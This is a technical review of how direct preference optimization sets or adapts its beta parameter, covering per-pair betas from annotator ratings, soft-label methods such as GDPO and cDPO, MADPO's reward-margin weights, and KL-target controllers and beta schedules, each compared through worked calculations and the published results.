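The annotators also make mistakes that averaging can't remove. In one of the published examples, the prompt asks whether "award_winner is starting organization" follows from "award_winner is beginning organization". Both responses wrongly answer no, and the chosen one justifies this by inventing a different second sentence about a journalist. All three annotators still accepted the dataset's preference with confidences between 0.7 and 0.9, and the pair received a beta of 0.189, well above the usual default. The template, which marks one response as the winner before asking for a rating, may have swayed them.

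### Half a million ratings and a frozen schedule

He et al. removed 11 duplicates and 101 pairs with empty fields from the 61,135 pairs in the UltraFeedback training set, leaving 61,023. Rating each remaining pair nine times takes about 549,000 calls, before any retries. If each call used 1,000 input tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the ratings would take about 550 million input tokens and cost about $550 at $1 per million. This is a one-time cost, since the same ratings can be reused in any number of training runs.

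Another 1,063 pairs dropped out because an annotator failed to return a usable rating, which left 59,960. Timeouts and malformed output caused some of these failures, and providers' content filters caused others. The pairs these filters blocked probably contain more unsafe content than the rest, so the method may lose some of the safety examples it is supposed to emphasize.

Betas set in advance don't adapt to the model being trained. The σ(−βΔ) factor still shrinks a pair's gradient as the model learns that pair, but beta stays the same whether the model mastered that kind of question long ago or keeps getting it wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model get the same betas, although the best fixed beta differs between models. An inaccurate rating also goes uncorrected for the whole run. He and colleagues acknowledge the lack of adaptation and suggest using the ratings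 as a starting point and adjusting from there during training. However, anyone can inspect the betas before training and reuse them exactly, which neither β-DPO nor ε-DPO allows.

### Soft labels as a smaller beta

Magnitude and confidence scores have arbitrary scales, so they are harder to interpret than the share of judges who prefer the chosen response. That share, p, is a soft label for the pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) uses soft labels to adjust beta.

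They replace each response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. On the log scale, the chosen response's term becomes

p · log π(y_w|x) + (1−p) · log π(y_l|x),

and the rejected response's term becomes the same expression with p and 1−p swapped. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p−1) times the original difference. The same happens for the reference policy, so the loss becomes

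−log σ(β(2p−1)Δ).

This is ordinary DPO with an effective beta of β(2p−1). The averages are not proper probability distributions, and Furuta and colleagues treat the missing normalising terms as constants. They call the method geometric DPO (GDPO).

At β = 0.1, a pair with p = 0.9 gets an effective beta of 0.08, and a pair with p = 0.55 gets 0.01, so the first is weighted eight times as heavily at the start of training. A pair with p = 0.5 gets an effective beta of 0 and has no effect on training.

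The older way to use soft labels is conservative DPO (cDPO), which adds the ordinary loss, weighted by p, to the loss for the reversed label, weighted by 1−p. This is the same as training on the votes of many annotators, and gives a gradient weight of β·[p − σ(βΔ)]. The table compares the methods at β = 0.1, where a negative value means the loss lowers the margin.

| Margin | DPO | GDPO, p = 0.9 | cDPO, p = 0.9 | GDPO, p = 0.55 | cDPO, p = 0.55 |
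|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Δ = 2 | 0.0450 | 0.0368 | 0.0350 | 0.0050 | 0.0000 |
| Δ = 20 | 0.0119 | 0.0134 | 0.0019 | 0.0045 | −0.0331 |

GDPO and cDPO push each pair equally hard at first. cDPO stops pushing the pair at p = 0.55 at Δ = 2 and the pair at p = 0.9 at Δ = 22, but GDPO never stops pushing either pair. At Δ = 20, GDPO pushes the pair at p = 0.9 harder than DPO does, although a tenth of the judges disagreed with the label.

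cDPO has the stronger theoretical support here. Under the Bradley–Terry model with equal noise for every pair, the stopping margin should be small when p is close to one half, and there is no reason to scale beta by 2p−1.

### What geometric averaging achieved

The experiments nevertheless favoured GDPO. Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They prompted PaLM 2-L to choose the better of two responses, compared the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged the results over both orders of the responses. Most soft labels for the original TL;DR and HH pairs were above 0.95, where GDPO differs little from DPO. They therefore built more closely matched pairs by pairing each dataset's chosen responses with ones from PaLM 2-L. They also made three datasets of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film,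 with many labels between 0.65 and 0.9.

The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's answer to one from PaLM 2-L.

| Dataset | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

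GDPO beat DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Furuta and colleagues say that geometric averaging helps more where moderate labels are common. For GDPO, this holds in comparisons against GPT-4's answers but not against PaLM 2-L's. Against GPT-4's answers, the gain was 3.0 to 6.2 points on the plan datasets and 0.7 to 3.6 on the others. PaLM 2-L both supplied the soft labels and judged the results, so GDPO trained on more information about the judge's preferences than DPO, which used only which response was preferred.

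GDPO also needed a larger base beta than DPO, doing best at 0.3 rather than 0.1 in a sweep from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan. With a base of 0.3, a unanimous pair gets a beta of 0.3 and a pair at p = 0.55 gets 0.03, almost exactly the range that He and colleagues later chose. Furuta and colleagues describe the larger base as a filter because it keeps the influence of clear pairs strong while the influence of close pairs shrinks.

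Furuta and colleagues attribute cDPO's poor results to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, cDPO reproduced the training data so faithfully that its most likely action had a low reward, while DPO and GDPO shifted towards high-reward actions. On Plasma Plan, cDPO was on average the best of the three at predicting which response the rater preferred. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% on pairs involving GPT-4's answers. A simpler explanation is that cDPO stops early and so changes the model less. Lowering beta would widen all its stopping margins, but Furuta and colleagues plot a beta sweep only for DPO and GDPO.

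### Where the confidence comes from

Few preference datasets have enough votes per pair to estimate p directly, so a model's confidence often has to stand in for human agreement. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) includes a small test of that substitution, in which two of its authors labelled the same 204 comparisons that a judge model had rated. They agreed on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and 82% of those where its probability reached the maximum of 0.9. Two people who each independently pick the judge's preferred response 90% of the time would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, so the judge's top confidence was well calibrated to these two raters.

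Methods that use annotator agreement have mostly filtered or reweighted training pairs instead of changing beta. *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexist text, ranks and filters pairs by annotator agreement and token-level uncertainty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) first estimates how reliable each annotator is, then weights each pair by the agreement among reliable annotators. It leaves out tie votes because an annotator who sees no difference isn't contradicting anyone.

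*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models preference strength as variable. When another group reproduced the log-normal version on Llama-3.1-8B, it only tied with DPO, winning 50.0% and 48.1% of comparisons on two sets of prompts.

That group was Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, and their own method comes closest to setting beta from estimated noise. They use the HelpSteer datasets, in which annotators also mark how strongly they prefer a response. The input to the logistic function becomes

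(β₀Δ − τ·m) / q(x),

where m is the marked strength, τ is a scaling constant, and q(x) is a scale for the prompt between 0.5 and 2. The effective beta is β₀/q(x), so it can be anywhere from half to twice the base value. Since q depends only on the prompt, all pairs from one prompt share a beta.

To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's margins on the prompts it hasn't seen. A small network then learns to predict q from the prompt. Training pushes q up, and so beta down, where the margin is below the marked strength, and pushes q down where the margin is above it. Lower margins thus lead to a lower beta, as in β-DPO and unlike in ε-DPO, but the margins come from models that never trained on the prompt.

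The best version also divides each response's log-probability change by its length. It was compared with an otherwise identical version that fixed q at 1 for every prompt. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the version with learned scales won 65.3% of comparisons against DPO, and the constant version won 56.6%. The learned version won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the constant version. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% for the learned version and 17.8% for the constant version. This control isolates the effect of varying the scale more cleanly than the ε-DPO ablations or the GDPO experiments do. However, each result comes from one random seed, and a reward model judged the HelpSteer3 comparisons.

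Khorasani and colleagues warn against reading q as annotator noise. One pair per prompt isn't enough to determine q, as with Kruzhilov's noise scale. Several pairs are enough if their marked strengths are inconsistent. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all with strength 1. No set of scores for the three responses gives a gap of 1 for every pair, and this inconsistency determines q. If A instead beats C with strength 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly and q remains undetermined. Most prompts in the paper's data have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that, without the correction for length, prompts whose responses vary more in length can get a larger q even when nothing else differs.

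### Hard comparisons and wrong labels

A low confidence score can mean either that the two responses are similar in quality or that the label is wrong. Ideally, training would give similar responses a small margin, and would drop a mislabelled pair or reverse its label.

A low beta does neither, although it limits the damage from a wrong label. Suppose the model has already learned the right preference from similar, correctly labelled pairs, so that a mislabelled pair has Δ = −20. The pair's gradient weight is 0.299 at β = 0.3 and 0.019 at β = 0.03, so the lower beta still pushes the model in the wrong direction, but about 15 times less strongly.

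SP²DPO multiplies magnitude by confidence, so its beta can't distinguish the two kinds of doubt. A small difference with a sure label (0.2 × 0.9) and a large difference with a suspect label (0.9 × 0.2) both give a beta of 0.079. The prompts add to the problem by asking annotators to lower their confidence for ambiguity, subjectivity and possible label errors alike. However, the data includes the separate ratings, so a developer could send the pairs with large magnitude and low confidence for relabelling and keep those with small magnitude and high confidence.

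GDPO makes smaller updates on every pair whose label is uncertain, but Furuta and colleagues, who proposed it, note that a moderate label may arise because both responses are good, and that such pairs can be more informative than clear ones. Their models did better on the closer pairs they had built than on the original datasets.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight w, the probability that its label reflects the true preference instead of the opposite. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Unlike the other methods in this section, this one updates the weights during training, after a first round of plain DPO. Only pairs on which the model contradicts the label can lose weight.

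They also prove a limit on what any method can infer from a single label. Even if the true reward gap were known, a method would misjudge whether a label is flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), assuming that flipped and correct labels are equally common beforehand. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about log n, which is 11 for 60,000 pairs. On a close comparison, one label isn't enough to tell whether the annotator made a mistake or had the less common opinion.

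Their language-model experiment suggests that identifying which labels are wrong may matter less than expected. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unreversed labels, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
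| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO, which sorts pairs into clean, tied and flipped, did as well as Luo and colleagues' method, although its corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance. Luo and colleagues' method put 26% to 51% of its total correction on reversed pairs, but it caught only about 30% of the reversals and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage must come from something other than detecting errors, perhaps from reducing the influence of every pair that is difficult for the model.

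Random reversals also imitate human mistakes imperfectly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to select pseudo-labels (labels that the model itself predicts), also creates its noise by swapping the two responses. A random swap is as likely to hit an obvious pair as a close one, whereas people probably err more often on close pairs, where a single label is least informative. Distinguishing a hard comparison from a mistaken label on those pairs takes several independent votes on the same pair. An even split suggests a hard comparison, while a lone dissenting label among many suggests a mistake.

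## Weighting pairs by a reward model's margin

Collecting extra human votes on every pair is expensive. A reward model trained on many labelled pairs is a cheaper substitute, since it can predict how annotators would usually judge a pair, and its prediction may differ from the pair's single label. Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO (MADPO) keeps beta fixed and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the reward model's margin. The weights are meant to imitate a per-pair beta that is low for close pairs and high for easy ones, the same direction as in β-DPO.

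### From margin to weight

MADPO first trains a reward model r on the preference pairs. For each pair it then computes the reward margin

h = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l).

The reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer y_w is σ(h). A negative h means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and such a pair is "disputed" below. The margin determines a coefficient:

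c(|h|) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + k·exp(λ(|h| − τ))), with k = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

The constant k makes c equal exactly 1 at the threshold τ, which separates close pairs from easy ones. Below τ, c rises towards c_max, which must be greater than 1. Above τ, it falls towards c_min, which lies between 0 and 1. λ sets how abruptly c changes around the threshold. The weight is then

- w(h) = σ(c·h)/σ(h) if h > −τ
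- w(h) = 1 if h ≤ −τ

and the policy trains on the loss −w(h)·log σ(βΔ). The reward model stays frozen during this stage, so each pair's weight is constant.

The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7 from one of Rho's experiments, with c_min = 0.25 and λ = 1 chosen for illustration.

| Reward margin h | Reward model's probability for the label | c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
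| −3 | 0.047 | 3.74 | 0.0003 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 3.96 | 0.069 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The two effects Rho describes, amplifying close pairs and dampening easy ones, are both weak. No weight in this setting exceeds about 1.42. The weight of an easy pair approaches one half as c approaches 0, so a c_min near zero can't make the model almost entirely ignore obvious preferences, though Rho suggests it can. The weights of mildly disputed pairs change by far the most. Between h = −2 and h = −6, the weight is 0.01 or less, which practically removes those pairs from training.

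### Sharper labels

Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair whose true margin is 1. About 73 prefer y_w and 27 prefer y_l. MADPO's weighting changes these counts to about 98 and 2, which still add up to 100. If the reward model is accurate, weighting preserves the total for every margin below τ. On average, then, MADPO gives close pairs the same weight as ordinary DPO but makes their labels more one-sided. The expected loss is the same as in conservative DPO with a soft label of σ(c·h), which is 0.98 in this example.

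Much of MADPO's benefit may therefore come from cleaning the data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check the labels in several open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a mixture that left out pairs with doubtful labels, low-quality prompts and redundant samples. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks. They found that filtering on the reward model's scores alone wasn't enough, so these results support cleaning in general more than MADPO's particular weights.

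Rho's explanation is that the model learns most from close pairs. But *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of 84 trained models, found that training worked poorly on pairs whose chosen response scored only slightly above the rejected one. The best results usually came from pairs with well-separated rewards. Both can be true if close pairs are useful only when their labels are reliable.

Rho criticizes β-DPO's filter for discarding pairs that may still be informative, and describes MADPO as data-preserving. MADPO keeps every pair, but a pair with a weight of 0.0003 has almost no influence on the model. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues designed to correct suspect labels instead of discarding them, won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%. PLC-DPO evaluates labels by the policy's own margin,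 so it doesn't need a reward model.

### Where the loss is lowest

Rho claims that under MADPO the best policy satisfies βΔ = c·h for every pair, whereas under ordinary DPO it would satisfy βΔ = h. If so, c directly controls the stopping margin, and applying it is equivalent to dividing beta by c.

The expected loss over both label orders shows where the claim holds. For a pair with true margin h > 0, a share σ(h) of the labels favours y_w and a share σ(−h) favours y_l. The weighted loss is lowest at

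βΔ = log[σ(h)·w(h) / (σ(−h)·w(−h))].

Below the threshold, the weights cancel σ(h) and σ(−h), which leaves log[σ(c·h)/σ(−c·h)] = c·h, as claimed. Above the threshold, the reversed label has a margin of −h ≤ −τ, so its weight is 1 and the result is

βΔ = log[σ(c·h)/σ(−h)].

At h = 10 and c = 0.2, this is about 9.9, while c·h is 2. Even c = 0 gives 9.3. The dampening can lower βΔ by at most log 2, about 0.69, however large h is.

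The paper's appendix agrees with this calculation. The proof of βΔ = c·h explicitly covers only the close pairs, although the proposition is stated for all pairs. A second proof, for the easy pairs, sets w(−h) to 1 and gets the same expected loss as above. It shows only that the best βΔ rises with c, which is correct, but the rise is far too small to give an easy pair the stopping margin of a high beta.

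The cap on w causes the problem, but the method can't simply drop it. Rho added the cap because very large weights make training unstable. At h = 10, only one label in about 22,000 favours y_l, and each of these labels would need a weight of about 2,600 to make the preference look like βΔ = 2.

The loss can also be lowest at a smaller βΔ for a pair with a larger reward margin. In the table's settings, the minimum is at βΔ = 13.5 for a margin of 4 but at about 9.9 for a margin of 10. If three responses to one prompt have rewards 8, 4 and 0, the minimum is at βΔ = 13.5 for each neighbouring pair but at 8 for the pair with rewards 8 and 0. That pair's βΔ must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 27, so no policy can reach all three minima. Per-pair betas create the same conflict.

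### A weight in place of a lower beta

For a close pair, MADPO can have the same stopping margin as ordinary DPO with a lower beta. At β = 0.1 and h = 1, its loss is lowest at Δ ≈ 40, as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.025. But for a label that agrees with the reward model, the first-step push (β/2 times the loss weight) is 0.067 under MADPO, compared with 0.013 under ordinary DPO at the lower beta. MADPO therefore avoids the slow start that a small beta causes, but its gradient also fades sooner because σ(−βΔ) still contains the larger beta.

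These stopping points require both label orders to influence the model, through either repeated labels or similar pairs with opposite labels. Most pairs have a single label, and for such a pair by itself, the weight changes only the size of the gradient. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights affect a network early in training but matter less with each pass through the data once the network can fit all the labels. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. The effect of MADPO's weights could fade in the same way, although a short DPO run may end before that happens.

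### Results on TL;DR

Rho tested MADPO on TL;DR with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only pairs for which annotators had recorded their confidence. All methods used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, and Rho chose settings using a separate validation set.

A language model judged each pair of summaries for 1,000 held-out posts twice, with the summaries' positions swapped, and a summary won only if the model preferred it both times. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The table shows MADPO's lowest and highest net win rates across sampling temperatures.

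| Opponent | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 | +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 | +35.0 |
| β-DPO | +2.2 | +11.3 |

With 1,000 posts, the standard error of a net win rate is at most about 3.2 points. The lead over DPO is far larger than that, while the lead over β-DPO ranges from less than one standard error to clearly more than one at the highest temperature. Testing at several temperatures doesn't measure how much the result would change if both models were retrained.

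These scores also suggest that β-DPO is well ahead of DPO on this dataset, since MADPO beat β-DPO narrowly and DPO easily. Wu and colleagues had credited much of β-DPO's gain on TL;DR to its filter. MADPO and β-DPO both reduce the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with a model's scores, so limiting the effect of bad labels may explain the gains on TL;DR, whichever model supplies the scores.

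An ablation tested the weighting of close pairs and easy pairs separately. The amplification-only version sets w = 1 when |h| ≥ τ, and the regularization-only version sets w = 1 when |h| < τ. The scores below are measured against the model before preference training.

| Method | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Regularization only | 48.3 to 52.4 |
| Amplification only | 80.0 to 83.0 |

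Almost all of the gain comes from the part that changes weights below the threshold. That part both raises the weight of close, agreed pairs and nearly removes the mildly disputed ones, so the ablation doesn't show which change matters. Running ordinary DPO without the disputed pairs would help separate the two effects. In direct comparisons, the full method and the amplification-only version were about equal at temperatures of 0.25 and above. At temperature 0, the full method led by 5.2 points, which Rho takes as evidence that the dampening is needed. A lead of that size is near the limit of what sampling error could produce, and the expected-loss calculation gives little reason to expect it.

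In sensitivity tests at β = 0.1 and τ = 7, the net win rate against the starting model rose from about 39.0 at c_max = 2 to 58.7 at c_max = 6. Raising c_max increases the stopping margins of all close pairs, much as lowering a fixed beta would, so some of the gain may come from weaker regularization across the whole dataset.

An earlier experiment used IMDB film reviews, a 270-million-parameter model and synthetic preferences generated by a reward model. MADPO's average reward was 33.3% higher than β-DPO's on the cleanest data but only 10.5% higher on the noisiest. This setting favours MADPO, because a trained reward model should recover another reward model's preferences more easily than those of human annotators.

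### How far the reward model can be trusted

MADPO depends entirely on the reward margins. Rho proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss, and concludes that the method is robust. The bound grows with the factor 2 + e^(−4a) + e^(4a), where a is the largest absolute reward that the model can assign. Margins of 7 require a to be at least 3.5, so the factor is at least about 1.2 million, and the bound is almost uninformative about a real training run.

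In the table's settings, the weight is 0.01 at h = −6 and 1 at h = −7, so an error of one unit can change a pair's influence a hundredfold. The loss also magnifies errors on close pairs. If annotators split 73 to 27, which corresponds to a margin of 1, but the reward model estimates 3, the loss is lowest at βΔ = 9.2 instead of 4.0, and the policy learns to treat a fairly close call as practically certain.

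The paper's stress test examines a narrower kind of stability. Rho reversed the labels of TL;DR pairs with h above 7, made these pairs 30% of the data, and trained without gradient clipping, which normally limits the size of each update. The gradient norm jumped by orders of magnitude without the cap on w, but stayed close to that of ordinary DPO with it. Much of this follows from the formula, since the reversed pairs have a weight of exactly 1. The test tracked gradients, so it shows that training stays stable but not that the model learns the right preferences. With the cap, the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly get full weight, while those it contradicts more mildly get almost none.

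The test also suggests that the margins may be too large. If the 30% is a share of the whole training set, as the description suggests, the reward model gave at least that many pairs a probability above 99.9%. People seldom agree so completely about summaries, as the human raters in Rafailov and colleagues' comparison showed. One likely cause is that Rho trained the reward model on the same pairs it later scored, so it could partly memorise their labels. If it memorises a wrong label, the pair looks like one people agree on and keeps its full weight. Khorasani and colleagues avoided this by measuring each prompt with auxiliary models that had not trained on it. MADPO could do the same, but it would require training several reward models.

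## Beta schedules and feedback control

MADPO keeps beta fixed and changes the weight of each pair. Schedules and controllers instead use one beta for all pairs and change it during training. A schedule follows a curve chosen before the run. Controllers, which were in use before DPO, measure a quantity during the run, usually the KL divergence, and correct beta when that quantity misses its target.

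### Steering towards a KL target

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF. One version of PPO maximises reward minus β times a KL divergence. The divergence compares the policy before an update with the policy after it, so the penalty limits the size of each update. After every update, the rule compares the measured divergence with a target:

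- If it is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves.
- If it is above 1.5 times the target, β doubles.
- Otherwise β stays the same.

With a target of 0.01, a measured divergence of 0.02 doubles β and one of 0.005 halves it. Schulman and colleagues wanted β to adapt because a single value rarely suits different problems, or even one whole training run. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74 and the fixed penalty between 0.62 and 0.72. The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02, and the main advantage of adapting β was that its starting value hardly mattered. Both penalties did worse than PPO's better-known clipped version, which scored up to 0.82.

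Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language models and measured the divergence from the pretrained model instead of from the previous policy. Runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller was gentler:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

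β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β changes by at most 2% per update, however far the KL divergence is from its target, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

Researchers still use both designs in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reuses the halve-or-double rule but keeps β between 0.01 and 5. *Pixelis* (2026), which concerns models that reason about images, uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. With the paper's settings, a KL divergence stuck at 0.20 against a target of 0.15 raises β by about 1.5% per step from the current error alone. After ten such steps, the accumulated error adds another 2.5%.

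In all these methods, the objective contains a KL penalty whose gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a higher β strengthens that pull. The DPO loss has no such term. If a pair has only one label, its gradient raises the margin at any β. A higher β can weaken this effect, but the gradient can lower the margin only when the pair has conflicting labels. A controller for DPO can therefore slow the policy's drift from the reference but can do little to reverse it.

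### Planned schedules

One argument for raising β during training is that the policy is furthest from the reference late in training, so it needs the most restraint then. The argument for lowering β is that pairs lose influence as their margins grow, and a lower β restores it. Under Adam, either schedule acts mainly through σ(−βΔ). At β = 0.01, a pair with Δ = 60 counts 71% as much as an unlearned pair. Halving β raises that to 85%, and doubling it lowers it to 46%.

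*Beyond Pairs* (2026), which extends DPO from pairs to graphs of preferences, schedules a separate KL coefficient rather than the β inside the logistic function. The coefficient is meant to stabilise early training, so it warms up and then decays to zero. This removes the restraint when the policy has had the most time to drift, whereas a rising β would strengthen it then.

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, tested three planned schedules directly. Write f for the fraction of training completed, β₀ for the starting value and β_end for the final one. The schedules are:

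- linear: β₀ + f·(β_end − β₀)
- cosine: β₀ + ½·(1 − cos πf)·(β_end − β₀)
- exponential: β₀ · (β_end/β₀)^f

All three started at 0.01 and ended at the final value reached by the paper's own feedback rule, described below. Qu and colleagues don't give that value, but their other measurements suggest it was about 0.006 or lower. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

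| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beta, 0.01 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Linear schedule | 19.7 | 18.4 |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Feedback rule | 22.7 | 21.1 |

Each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the three schedules are indistinguishable from the fixed β and from one another. The schedules also give similar values of β. If β falls from 0.01 to 0.005, its value a quarter of the way through the run is 0.0093 on the cosine schedule, 0.0088 on the linear one and 0.0084 on the exponential one. The learning rate decays too, and the last quarter of the run accounts for only about 3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so the final values of β hardly matter.

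The more a schedule lowers β early in the run, when the steps are large, the higher its length-controlled score. That would make sense if this setup simply favoured a lower β. Plain DPO scored 8.7% at a fixed β of 0.1, 10.4% at 0.05 and 19.2% at 0.01, the lowest value tested. A run at a fixed β of 0.007 would help show whether changing β over time matters.

These results cover only falling schedules. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, includes an "annealed" baseline but doesn't specify whether beta rises or falls, or along what curve, so that baseline's scores don't help evaluate schedules.

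### Lowering beta as margins grow

The feedback rule in Qu and colleagues' table moves β in the opposite direction from a KL-target controller. After each batch, it computes the average margin m and updates

β ← β · exp(−η·(βm − z)),

where z is a target for the scaled margin and η sets the speed. When βm is above the target, β falls. The rule starts only once σ(−βm) has dropped below a threshold, which happened at step 84 in one run of about 480 steps.

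The rule settles where β = z/m, with m the mean margin. With the Llama setting of z = 0.4, a mean margin of 65 gives a β of about 0.006, and a margin of 130 gives half that. The σ factor at the mean margin therefore stays near 0.40, or 80% of its starting value, however far the policy has moved. Under a fixed β, this factor shrinks as the policy learns the pairs, which the rule is designed to prevent. Only the decaying learning rate and the end of the run limit how far the policy drifts.

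The rule is stable when η·z lies between 0 and 2. At the default η of 0.1, each step removes about 4% of a small deviation from the target, so the deviation halves in about 17 steps. Qu and colleagues tested the limit on HH, where z = 0.4 puts it at η = 5. At that value the signal fluctuated widely, and at η = 8 it no longer tracked the target.

They also found that gradient norms averaged 73 after the rule switched on, compared with 90 for plain DPO. They take this as a sign that the rule doesn't work simply by making gradients larger. But the gradient has a leading factor of β, so lowering β shrinks it anyway.

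The feedback rule beat the exponential schedule by 2.4 points, but that lead depends on the choice of z. Its score of 22.7% was the best among eight targets. The other five targets between 0.35 and 0.70 scored between 19.5% and 21.1%, within 0.8 points of the exponential schedule. Llama did much worse at lower targets, scoring 14.7% at z = 0.3 and 4.3% at z = 0.2, the target that forces β lowest. The latter score was below the 6.8% it had scored before preference training. A model can drift too far as β falls, although Qwen3-8B still scored 18.6% at the same target.

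The rule is more useful when β starts at a poor value. Starting from β = 0.8, it reached 15.2%, while DPO scored 6.6%. Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO, which also changes a shared β during training, scored 6.9%. Qu and colleagues raised the 15.2% to 19.7% by comparing the run's early σ factors with those of a run that started at 0.01, then lowering z to make up the shortfall. This correction requires a good run to compare against, so it can't replace the search for a good starting value.

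### DualLoop-DPO

Chai's DualLoop-DPO applies the KL-target idea to DPO and adds a faster rule that responds to uncertainty. The β in the loss is

β = β_base · (1 + 4H),

where H is the entropy of the current batch, a measure of how uncertain the model is. This is the fast loop, which lets β jump from one batch to the next. Chai argues that a low β produces weak gradients on pairs the model is unsure about, so uncertain batches need a higher one.

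The slow loop adjusts the base value:

β_base ← β_base · exp(0.01 · (KL_avg − 0.04) / 0.04).

KL_avg is a moving average that gives the newest measurement a weight of 0.1. β_base starts at 0.1, and the rule clips it to between 0.05 and 2.0. A dead band leaves β_base unchanged while KL_avg is within 10% of the target, between 0.036 and 0.044.

Chai describes a high β as the cause of excessive drift from the reference policy. If that is right, the slow loop would make the drift worse, because it raises β when the KL divergence is too high. The fast loop uses a higher β as a stronger push, while the slow loop uses it as a restraint. Each can be right, depending on whether a pair's βΔ is below or above the 1.28 threshold.

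### How far each loop can move beta

Chai's runs last 120 steps. The table shows the β_base that the slow loop would reach if the smoothed KL divergence stayed constant for the whole run, and the value that the fast loop would compute from it when H = 1.

| Smoothed KL | Change per step | Base beta after 120 steps | Beta in the loss at H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | 0.05 (floor, reached at step 70) | 0.25 |
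| 0.02 | −0.5% | 0.055 | 0.27 |
| 0.036 to 0.044 | none | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | +1.0% | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 0.12 | +2.0% | 1.10 | 5.5 |

Reaching the ceiling of 2.0 would require the smoothed KL divergence to average 0.14, 3.5 times the target. The policy starts at the reference, so the KL divergence starts at zero and the slow loop first lowers β. If the KL divergence rose steadily and reached the target at step 60, β_base would have fallen to about 0.074 by then. *Pixelis* tuned its controller to approach its target within 200 steps, longer than Chai's whole run.

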